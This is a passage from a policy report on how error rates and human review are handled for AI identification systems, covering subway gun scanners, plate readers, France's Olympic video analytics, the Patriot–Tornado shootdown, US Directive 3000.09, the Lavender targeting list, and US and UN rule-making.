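ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports a false positive rate of 4.29%, calculated as a share of all scans. If the 12 knives also came from alerts, 118 of the 130 alerts (91%) were false. The police declined to say whether the knives were illegal blades or tools that passengers may carry, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). If all 12 were legal tools, no alert found anything that passengers were forbidden to have.

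Mayor Eric Adams predicted that every turnstile would eventually be able to detect a gun. The subway carries more than three million passengers on a typical weekday, so screening them all at the pilot's false-alarm rate would produce about 130,000 false alarms a day, and an officer would have to search someone to resolve each one.

The scanners found no guns, though they may have deterred people from bringing them, which was one of the aims. But only about 92 people a day passed through the scanners, and anyone with a gun could have used another entrance. By the 3/n rule, as many as one passenger in 900 could have been carrying a gun without the pilot finding any, even if the scanners never miss. The police published their results in four sentences, which omitted how long each scan took, how many officers the scanners needed and how many passengers refused. Without those figures, nobody can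 compare the scanners with putting the same officers on the platforms.

### Number-plate readers

A plate reader turns a photograph of a plate into a string of characters and looks that string up in a list. The number of false alerts from misreading depends on how many plates are read (*N*), the share misread (*m*), and the chance that the wrong string is on the list (*h*).

False alerts = N × m × h

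A patrol car that reads 5,000 plates in a shift and misreads 1% of them will produce an average of one false alert every ten shifts if one in 500 possible plate numbers is on the list. A force with 100 such cars would get ten a shift.

In March 2009 a licence-plate reader in San Francisco misread a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7. The resulting number belonged to a stolen truck, but Green was driving a Lexus saloon. Officers did not read the plate themselves before they stopped her at gunpoint, made her kneel and handcuffed her. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that a jury should decide whether the stop was reasonable, and the city later settled for $495,000.

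A plate reader can also read every character correctly and still lead police to the wrong car. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held Brittney Gilliam and four girls aged 6 to 17 at gunpoint in a car park. Her plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle registered in Montana. In 2024, the city agreed to pay $1.9 million.

A check that takes seconds would have prevented both stops. Unlike comparing two strangers' faces, comparing seven characters, the state and the type of vehicle takes no special skill, and the answer is rarely in doubt. Requiring officers to make this check before switching on their lights would do more good, with less effort, than most human review of face matches by police.

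The check would not prevent misuse of a correctly read plate. *Flock, l’entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis* (Chatellier, 2026), written for the French data protection regulator's research unit, reports that cases of misuse of Flock Safety's American camera network multiplied in 2026 and that some customers ended their contracts. Plate readers give police a record of where a car has been, even if it was never on a list, so the requirement of necessity applies to them almost as strongly as to live facial recognition.

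### France's Olympic experiment

France has tested object detection more openly than any other country covered here. A law of 19 May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics, allowed software to analyse live video from cameras and drones at sports, recreational and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm, and on the transport serving them. A decree limited the software to eight kinds of event:

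- abandoned objects;
- the presence or use of weapons;
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way;
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- sudden crowd movements;
- overcrowding;
- fires.

The law banned facial recognition, any other biometric processing and links to other databases. The software could only alert an operator to an event, and an alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual.

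The same law required an evaluation committee (Comité d’évaluation), whose members included parliamentarians and representatives of the services using the software. Its report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), covers trials by the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. The table gives results from the 2024 Olympics for SNCF and RATP and from the Paralympics for the police.

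| Category | User | Alerts | False | Alerts the operator judged worth acting on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden areas | RATP | 1,546 | 21% | 11 |
| Overcrowding | RATP | 346 | 12% | 1 |
| Abandoned objects | RATP | 193 | 78% | 2 |
| Abandoned objects | SNCF | 270 | 62% | 21 |
| Overcrowding | Paris police | 401 | 10% | not given by category |
| Wrong direction | Paris police | 21 | 0% | not given by category |
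| Fires | Paris police | 7 | 43% | not given by category |
| Crowd movements | Paris police | 2 | 0% | not given by category |

Three-quarters of RATP's alerts were correct, but only 14 of 2,085, about one in 150, mattered to the people receiving them. The committee separated technical errors, where the software was wrong, from operational errors, where it correctly detected something nobody needed to know about. Of the 102 abandoned objects the software correctly found for SNCF, 81 were cleaning equipment.

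The software sometimes mistook seated or motionless people, especially homeless people, for abandoned objects. The committee called this more serious than the software's confusion over benches and bins. Only Cannes tested gun detection. At its film festival in May 2024, the software raised false alarms over an outstretched arm and someone scratching their nose, and missed some guns that police officers were wearing close to their bodies. It later did better with lower cameras, and spotted soldiers' rifles at the Christmas market. It also flagged a blunt sword that someone had won at a fairground stall. Police went to check, which was the only time anyone was sent out in response to an alert in the Cannes trials. The software was very bad at detecting fires and people who had fallen. It mistook headlights and illuminated signs for flames and, in Cannes, a pavement for a person.

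The low rates of false alerts in other categories are partly due to the software's settings. RATP set the speed threshold for detecting a crowd movement so high that the software reported none during the Olympics. Missed events were rarely counted, because someone would have had to watch all the footage and compare it with the alerts. The committee wanted staff to test the software by deliberately leaving bags and entering forbidden areas.

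The software raised 37,194 alarms at the festival. Operators dealt with 25,639 of them, none of which required an officer on the ground, and nobody dealt with the other 11,555. A legal requirement for human control does little when alerts arrive faster than people can look at them.

The committee described the software's usefulness as limited but real. The Paris police credited it with a single intervention, for an intrusion on a large, thinly patrolled site at Vaires-sur-Marne. Elsewhere there were already so many officers that it added little. SNCF didn't use the software at stations near the Stade de France, where it had plenty of staff, or at stations where nobody could respond in time. The software is needed only where people would otherwise miss an event and someone is close enough to act on the alert.

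### What became of the experiment

The experiment was due to end on 31 March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it through a bill on transport security, but in April the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck out the extension because it had no link to that bill, according to the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025). According to a Sénat summary, the results were too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and there were several reasons to continue testing.

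Parliament then extended the experiment to the end of 2027 in the law on the 2030 Winter Olympics, whose final text the Senate adopted on 5 February 2026. Months later the government asked for three more years. In the Senate debate, reported in Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*, Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie objected that the software did not work on crowd movements or weapons and gave uneven results on abandoned objects. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called it an indispensable aid to operators facing many screens.

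A law of 18 August 2026 gave Nuñez the extension, prolonging the experiment to the end of 2030 and opening it to buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to threats, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026). The Constitutional Council limited each authorisation at permanently threatened sites to three months, renewable. Protest marches remain outside the law. An experiment designed for one summer will now run for several years, although the published evaluation offers little support for several of its categories. The wider scope also weakens the safeguard of necessity, because a building can be "exposed" all year, whereas a football match ends the same evening.

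### Whether objects need lighter rules

Supporters of lighter rules can point out that object detectors don't identify people. The French software could report a bag but not look for its owner. It needs no face templates or database of people who have been arrested, so it avoids much of the intrusion that makes live facial recognition hard to justify. SNCF also has a practical need for such software. It has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them, and abandoned objects force it to set up a security cordon about 14,000 times a year. Applying the EU's rules on live facial recognition, with permission from a court or similar body before each use, would be excessive for software that detects suitcases.

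The harm from an error depends on how people respond to it. The Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025 led to short conversations at most. A wrong face match from a stored image can lead to a wrongful arrest, but usually after an investigation that gives police days to check the match. A false gun alert can leave only minutes to check, and officers who expect a gun are more likely to point their own. In Baltimore County, police had a boy in handcuffs about 20 minutes after software wrongly flagged a gun, and six minutes after the principal's call.

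Some systems that identify objects can also be used to identify people. In January 2026 Cannes planned to test software that searches up to 400 hours of recorded video for a vehicle, a number plate or a description of someone's clothes, according to Montecarlonews' *Cannes sperimenta l’intelligenza artificiale per velocizzare le indagini video* (2026). Someone who follows a red jacket from camera to camera can find out where its wearer lives without using a face template. The legal reform group JUSTICE (2026) argues that a law should therefore cover tools according to their purpose and function, including any that classify, match or monitor people for law enforcement.

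There is a good case for relaxing privacy safeguards, such as prior authorisation, for systems that identify objects. The case for relaxing human review and error-rate audits is weak, because these protect people from mistakes. Software whose alerts can send armed officers to a school needs stricter review rules than a face search does. A reviewer should confirm each alert before anyone calls the police, and the officers should receive the image. Software that helps staff find a lost suitcase needs much less review.

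### Which laws apply

Most existing rules depend on the type of data a system uses. The EU AI Act's limits on live identification cover biometric systems, and its list of high-risk uses in policing does not mention gun detectors, plate readers or bag scanners, so its human oversight requirement generally does not apply to them. Data protection law does apply to footage of people and to number plates, but someone in Allen's position could not base a complaint on biometric data, and deleting the image would not undo the arrest.

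France is stricter in requiring a specific law before authorities can use software to systematically analyse images from public cameras, even if the software identifies nobody. On 30 January 2026 the Conseil d'État, its highest administrative court, ruled against the city of Nice because no law authorised such analysis.

The American state laws that forbid police to arrest someone solely because of a face match do not cover alerts from gun-detection systems, but the Constitution still limits stops. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip about a young man with a gun at a bus stop did not justify searching him, because police had no reason to think the caller reliable. A lawyer could argue that an unreviewed alert is no more reliable than that call if fewer than 1% of the system's alerts need police.

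The UK government consulted on whether its new framework for police technology should cover object recognition. The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) explains that the government was considering this so that the law would keep up with constantly changing technology. The consultation gave hats, vehicles and bags as examples, and asked about software that can identify "objects linked to an individual". That wording suits a search for a suspect's jacket but fits an unattended bag poorly, because the software flags the bag when nobody seems to own it.

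The Home Office proposed a law covering only law enforcement organisations. JUSTICE wants it to cover private companies that use such tools for law enforcement in places like shops and leisure centres. The Baltimore County case supports a wider scope, because a school system bought the gun detector, employed most of its reviewers and decided who received its alerts. A law that bound only the police would not have applied until after the principal's call, when the mistake had already been made.

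## Rules on autonomous weapons

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human action, unlike a school's gun detector, whose alerts do nothing until someone calls the police. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. The American Patriot air-defence system can fire by itself in its automatic mode, and in another mode its crew approves each launch.

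### The Patriot and the Tornado

On 23 March 2003, in the first week of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own.

A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for recognising these missiles were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado also sent no reply to the radio signal that checks whether an aircraft is friendly, probably because its equipment had failed.

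The crew had about a minute to decide, and launched the missile themselves, believing they were under attack. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not easily compare their radar track with anyone else's. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and included little on spotting false alarms. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

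A human was in the loop, and the crew was trained and free to hold fire, but they lacked time and had no information from outside their own battery.

The error rate of the Patriot air-defense system depends heavily on the total used to calculate it. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft during the main fighting, and nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot batteries engaged. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, the second an American F/A-18 whose pilot died. Two errors in 41,000 flights is about 0.005%, but two errors in the 11 targets engaged is 18%. The second rate is much higher because enemy missiles were rare compared with friendly flights, as wanted people are rare in a crowd scanned for them.

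### What the law of war requires

The main rules on identifying targets are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined. The United States and Israel have not, though both accept that the basic duty to distinguish civilians from fighters binds every state. Four of its articles matter most here:

- Article 48 requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct their operations only against military objectives.
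- Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it is not.
- Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt.
- Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

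The duty to verify did not protect the Tornado's crew, because they were not civilians, but it would have protected the passengers of an airliner that the software had misclassified in the same way.

"Feasible" usually means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. A crew with one minute to act need not check as thoroughly as a staff with a week to plan. But the duty also falls on the planners, and the officers who sent out a battery with overly broad criteria and no proper communications had far more time than its crew.

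A commander must do nearly all the verification for an autonomous weapon before launch, because nobody will check the target afterwards. This requires knowing what is in the area and how often the weapon mistakes civilians or civilian objects there for military targets. Article 57 does not mention error rates, but a commander probably could not comply without knowing the weapon's error rate.

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt, but it sets no numerical threshold for doubt. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the rule applies only to substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the available information. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of fighters and wrongly labels 10% of civilian men as fighters. If half the men in the test were fighters, 90% of its "fighter"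 labels would be right. In a town where one man in 50 is a fighter, only about 16% would be right. A soldier who remembers the 90% figure from the test would feel little doubt about a label that is usually wrong.

Article 36 requires a state to review a weapon but not to publish the review or show it to anyone. It is also unclear whether software that only recommends targets counts as a weapon or a method of warfare, and whether updating that software requires a new review. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, proposes that the Australian military define which changes to the underlying model require a new review. This would be sensible, because retraining can change a classifier's errors even when the weapon carrying it stays the same.

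American policy on counter-drone weapons puts more weight on speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that on 28 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called for legal reviews of these weapons within ten days. The ten days start only when the reviewers have the information they need, so the memo need not shorten testing. It also exempts equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, from extensive review, although a gunner may fire at whatever the sensor reports.

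### Directive 3000.09

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on autonomous weapons and classifies them by who selects the target.

| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who chooses a single target or a "specific target group" | Depends on the weapon; some missiles need no further guidance |
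| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watch, and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable |
| Autonomous | The weapon | Possibly nothing |

The second category is formally part of the third. A semi-autonomous weapon can rely heavily on identification software, which may find, track and identify possible targets, rank those the operator has selected and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to attack.

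A specific target group is a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft. A model of tank does not qualify, so an operator who orders a weapon to attack any tank of that model is using it autonomously. Just Security's article describes a case the definition does not settle, in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones hunt for the tanks one by one, the software has to determine which ones belonged to the original group, and it is unclear whether the operator has still selected the targets.

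A weapon can also move between categories when its users operate it differently. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, operators still approved each attack.

#### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Weapons of every category must be designed so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapon uses force. The directive does not define the phrase. In 2016 the United States told the UN that the right level depends on the circumstances. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the phrase requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control. A commander who studies an area,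 knows the weapon's limits and launches it could comply without anyone seeing the target.

The vagueness has a practical justification. A warship under attack from 20 missiles cannot wait for an officer to approve each interception, and over open sea, with no friendly aircraft nearby, a fast object flying at the ship is probably a missile. Requiring approval every time could get the crew killed. But the vagueness also lets officials call almost any arrangement appropriate after an accident.

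#### Testing and senior review

The directive is more precise about testing. Weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to them. They must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they cannot, they must stop or get further input from an operator. After a software change, testers must check that safety features still work. Officials must also set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive does not require them to publish these. Minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which the department decides.

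Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before use, and two of the officials sit on both panels. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A substantial change to the algorithm or the intended targets requires a new review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the process in cases of urgent military need, and Congress now requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days.

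Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are supervised weapons that defend a manned base or ship against sudden or mass attack, as long as they target only materiel (equipment). A Patriot battery guarding an airfield against missiles fits this exemption. In 2003, Patriot software mistook an aircraft with two people inside for a missile. The exemption depends on the intended target, so it would cover the battery despite such a mistake.

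The directive also applies only to weapons, so software that compiles a list of people to attack may never go through this testing and review, even though it may cause more deaths than any autonomous drone.

### Approving a list

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published a report by Yuval Abraham about Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers said the software rated how likely individuals were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers said they had often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 10% wrong.

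The army disputes this account. According to The Cove's article, the army acknowledged that Lavender existed but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said its systems help analysts and do not replace them, and rejected +972's figures as baseless. It has also said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The army has not released records that would let an outsider decide between the two accounts.

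If the reported numbers are right, about 3,700 of the people marked were not militants. Checking for a man's voice or face would remove few of them. Even if one in five of them were women, removing those names would lower the error rate only from 10% to about 8%.

An average error rate is also little help in judging any one person, and Article 50 applies to each person individually. Suppose an army has a list of 100 suspected fighters. The evidence makes it nearly certain that 80 of them are fighters, but the other 20 are as likely to be civilians as fighters. The list is 90% right overall. Under the rule on doubt, the army should treat all 20 uncertain people as civilians, which would spare ten civilians and ten fighters. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on every name has little chance of telling the two groups apart.

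Supporters of such systems could answer that the final approval is only the last of many human decisions. The Cove's article imagines an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike, with a confidence score of 0.94 on the screen, after analysts from an allied force have spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. A quick approval can still be a real decision if people have already done the identification and the commander can question them. If software did the identification, the only human judgment is the commander's, made in those 90 seconds.

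The army partly chooses how much time is available for each name. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. Spending an hour on each would take 100 analysts about nine weeks. That is a heavy load in wartime, and intelligence about where people are goes out of date much faster. Still, an army that can spare 100 analysts would struggle to argue that a 20-second check was all that was feasible.

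More time would not help if reviewers spent it rereading the information the software had used. If Lavender marked someone because of his phone, for example, confirming that he owns the phone adds nothing. One question The Cove's article suggests for a military lawyer is whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". To corroborate the software's result, a reviewer might look for a recent sighting of the person with a fighting unit, or a report from a source who knows him.

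A person can exercise judgment over a list of names that software has compiled only by assessing each name on evidence that did not come from the software. Someone who signs the list, or checks a sample and adopts the rest, is judging the software rather than each person on the list. A sample can show, for example, that the software is right nine times in ten, but it cannot show which people on the full list are civilians included by mistake.

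The directive's categories would not reflect the difference. If an American officer approved a name from such a list and a missile then struck that person, the officer would have selected the target, so the missile would count as semi-autonomous and would not need senior review.

US doctrine may also be moving away from human approval of each action. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then be on the loop, able to interrupt actions, whereas they now start each one. The revision also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

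### The Senate's attempt to make it law

A directive binds the American armed forces only until the Pentagon changes it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to Xiaodon Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

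In sections 1647 and 1653 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee drew mainly on the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That act aims both to "maximize uses of autonomy" and to ensure "continuous and rigorous human oversight". The committee added parts of the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), by Mark Kelly, another Democrat.

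The bill would not define "appropriate", but it would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that they receive enough data to monitor it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would effectively ban lethal force by these systems without appropriate human judgment, as well as their use to launch nuclear weapons. The strength of the ban on lethal force would depend on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

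The most useful condition for counting errors is a duty to record the data and logic a weapon used to select its targets. A central repository would also record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) lists the repository among the bill's main AI provisions. But the office that would have to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the text does not address the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still use one.

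The bill is not yet law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm briefing of 17 November, reports that a Senate vote to open debate failed in July by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own version, which would direct the Pentagon to update its policy within a year and leave it more discretion over the content. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise, and both bills will expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reported that on 5 December Hegseth was still urging Congress to approve the defence budget and senators were contesting other parts of the bill. Expiry might only delay the provisions, since Democrats will control both chambers from January and Reed, who co-sponsored the provisions, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

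### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary and laser weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

On 5 September 2026 the convention's expert group finished three years of work. The group's text affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and would restrict systems that cannot comply. According to Human Rights Watch, which wants a binding treaty, Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened widely supported provisions. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

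All four matter for identification. A commander needs to know whether the weapon will behave in a new town as it did in tests, and how often it picks the right target. An investigator needs to find out why it chose a target and reconstruct what happened. Without the four words, the text affirms that people must exercise judgment but not that they must have the information to do it well. The omission doesn't cancel any existing duty, and a later text could restore the words.

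The review conference in Geneva in November had to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. By September, 76 states supported doing so, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the conference weakened their proposal, which began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By the early hours of 21 November, it was a mandate to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected, and by 3:30am "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

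Under the agreed mandate, experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible, the Turkish outlet Anews reported. Løvold, who favours binding rules, regards the outcome as a veto for Russia and the United States. The convention's rules do allow a veto, but in Løvold's account of the last night, the decisive objections came from Russia. The role of the United States is clearer in the changes made in September.

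Both governments have long maintained that the existing law of war is adequate. The states seeking a treaty disagree, and 42 of them called in 2025 for "meaningful human control", a phrase meant to be more demanding than the American one but no better defined. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. It regretted the outcome in November and urged governments to act on a resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 states backed in a UN General Assembly committee.

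Neither Patriot nor Lavender would clearly fall under the Red Cross's proposed bans. Patriot is meant to attack missiles and aircraft, so it would face restrictions at most. With Lavender, by either account, a person decided whether to attack. A treaty limited to weapons that select their own targets would not cover software that selects targets for people to attack.

A treaty would also be hard to verify. An inspector can count landmines, but a drone that needs human permission to attack and one that does not may differ only in a setting. Supporters can reply that a treaty would still shape what most armies buy and train for. They could also negotiate outside the convention, as states did when they banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, though the United States and Russia joined neither ban.

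### Why armed forces do not publish error rates

Neither the four articles of Additional Protocol I nor Directive 3000.09 requires an armed force to publish how often its systems misidentify targets. One reason is that the law of war judges each attack separately, by what the commander knew or should have known at the time. An honest mistake after a proper check may not break any rule, and no article limits how many such mistakes an army may make in a year. Congress receives annual reports on the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys, but these reports list the weapons without recording their errors.

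Armies also need secrecy. An enemy who learned that a classifier misses tanks parked under a certain kind of netting could use that netting to hide its tanks. This justifies withholding the conditions in which a system fails, and perhaps how often it misses targets. It is a much weaker reason to hide last year's overall share of wrong targets, which would not show an enemy how to evade the system. If even that figure is too sensitive to publish, auditors with security clearance could see it and tell legislators whether it exceeded an agreed limit.

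Wrongful attacks are harder to identify than wrongful arrests, because the dead cannot produce an alibi and investigators may be unable to reach the site of the strike. If the army recorded a dead civilian as a fighter because the software identified him as one, its figures count his death as a success. The Pentagon's published counts of civilian deaths, which Congress ordered in 2017, would also miss him. The Tornado inquiry could establish the truth because the dead were allied airmen whose identities nobody disputed.

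An army can avoid some of this difficulty by checking names before it attacks anyone. Abraham's sources described such a check on Lavender's list. If the sample was 300 names and 30 were wrong, the true error rate was probably between 7% and 14%, or about 2,500 to 5,200 people on a list of 37,000. A sample of 3,000 with the same share of errors would narrow the range to between 9% and 11%. Checking that many names would take 100 analysts less than a week at an hour a name.

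## How police and weapons rules compare, and what falls between them

Police in London must justify a live facial recognition deployment beforehand, and they publish their false alerts afterwards. An army whose software misidentifies a target is subject to different law and can keep its error rate secret. The table compares military rules with the stricter police rules in Britain, the EU and some American cities.

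| | Police facial recognition | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity test | Would a less intrusive method do? For live use, EU police also need a purpose on a closed list | Is the target military, and is the expected harm to civilians not excessive? |
| Human role | An officer checks each match; many rules forbid an arrest on the match alone | A commander decides to launch; US policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
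| Error measure | Wrong alerts per face and per alert; misses in staged trials | Failure thresholds that each armed force sets for itself |
| Auditor | Data protection regulator, police inspectorate, city inspector general | Testers and senior officials in the same department |
| Publication | Alerts, errors and arrests for live use in some forces; little on searches of stored images | General policy and some counts of civilian deaths; no misidentification rates |
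| Remedy for a victim | Can sue for wrongful arrest, discrimination or breach of data protection | Usually depends on a voluntary payment by the state that attacked |

Police and weapons rules are most similar in the role they give humans. Both require a person to decide, but they usually don't specify how long that person must take or what evidence they need.

Police and weapons rules differ most on counting errors. In April 2026, The Record reported, London's police commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, announced that facial recognition cameras had produced 12 false alerts from more than 3 million faces and that none of the people misidentified had been arrested. Campaigners can dispute such a figure by asking for the total number of alerts and calculating the error rate from that instead of from the number of faces scanned. Armed forces publish no comparable figure for software that identifies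 targets, so outsiders cannot challenge its error rate in the same way.

The necessity tests differ because they protect different people. Police must justify their use of a camera to everyone who walks past it. In war, the duty of care is to civilians, and Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires planners to choose the feasible means of attack that endangers them least. This is the closest rule in the law of war to a requirement to consider less intrusive methods.

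Robert Williams received $300,000 from Detroit after his wrongful arrest, but victims of a mistaken military attack seldom have a court that will hear their claims. The Protocol makes a state that breaks the law of war liable for compensation, but most courts have treated this as an obligation to other states rather than to individual victims. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours. The Pentagon admitted the mistake and offered voluntary condolence payments.

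### The exclusions for defence and national security

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is public or private. Its drafters reasoned that the EU treaties leave national security to member states and that international law is a better framework for regulating weapons. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, police who borrow an army's software must comply with the Act for as long as they use it.

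Governments therefore have a reason to call a search a national security matter. In 2020, in cases about orders to telecoms companies to keep customers' data, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this label alone does not take a measure outside EU law. EU law is much harder to apply to a system that an intelligence service builds and runs by itself. The European Convention on Human Rights still applies to such a system, but doesn't require anyone to declare an accuracy figure.

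In the United States the White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets rules for federal agencies. The current ones are in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Its strictest requirements cover "high-impact" AI, which Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* describes as AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people. An agency that uses such a system must:

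- test it before use, in conditions that reflect its real purpose;
- assess its likely effects in writing;
- monitor its performance and any harm it does;
- train the people who operate it;
- keep human oversight, with the ability to intervene;
- offer people a human review of, or appeal against, decisions made with it;
- collect feedback from users and the public.

An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Agencies must publish their waivers with a justification, along with a yearly list of their AI uses, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

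The Biden administration's version also required agencies to notify people harmed by a decision, reduce algorithmic discrimination and offer a way to opt out. Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025) notes that the new memorandum omits all three requirements. Losing the notice requirement weakens the right of appeal, because people can't appeal against a face match they don't know about.

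National security systems fall outside both 2025 memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), as Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* points out. Federal law defines these systems broadly, including those that involve intelligence work or the command of military forces, and equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to include a use in their published lists when in doubt, but exempts AI in national security systems or within the intelligence community.

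The exclusion predates the Trump administration. OMB (2024) explained that a presidential order had left these systems to a separate national security memorandum, which was to set its own risk rules. The framework that followed in October 2024 classified real-time identification of people solely by biometrics, for military or police action, as high-impact. But it was an executive policy, which a president can withdraw without Congress.

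### Mobile Fortify

The American rules have limited effect on some of the systems they cover. Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, photograph someone's face and search government records for a name. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) developed the app from technology used at ports of entry and runs the matching software, so ICE agents depend on software that another agency controls. By January 2026 agents had used the app more than 100,000 times, according to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*.

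The DHS face-scanning app draws on databases of more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). A version for local police would search about 250 million records. In the laboratory test of Corsight's software, the chance of a stranger matching any one record was about one in 100 million. At that rate, a search of 250 million records for someone who wasn't in them would return at least one stranger more than nine times in ten. Reducing this to one search in 1,000 would require a chance per record of one in 250 billion. Better software with a stricter threshold might achieve that on a clear photograph, but agents often photograph frightened people in poor light.

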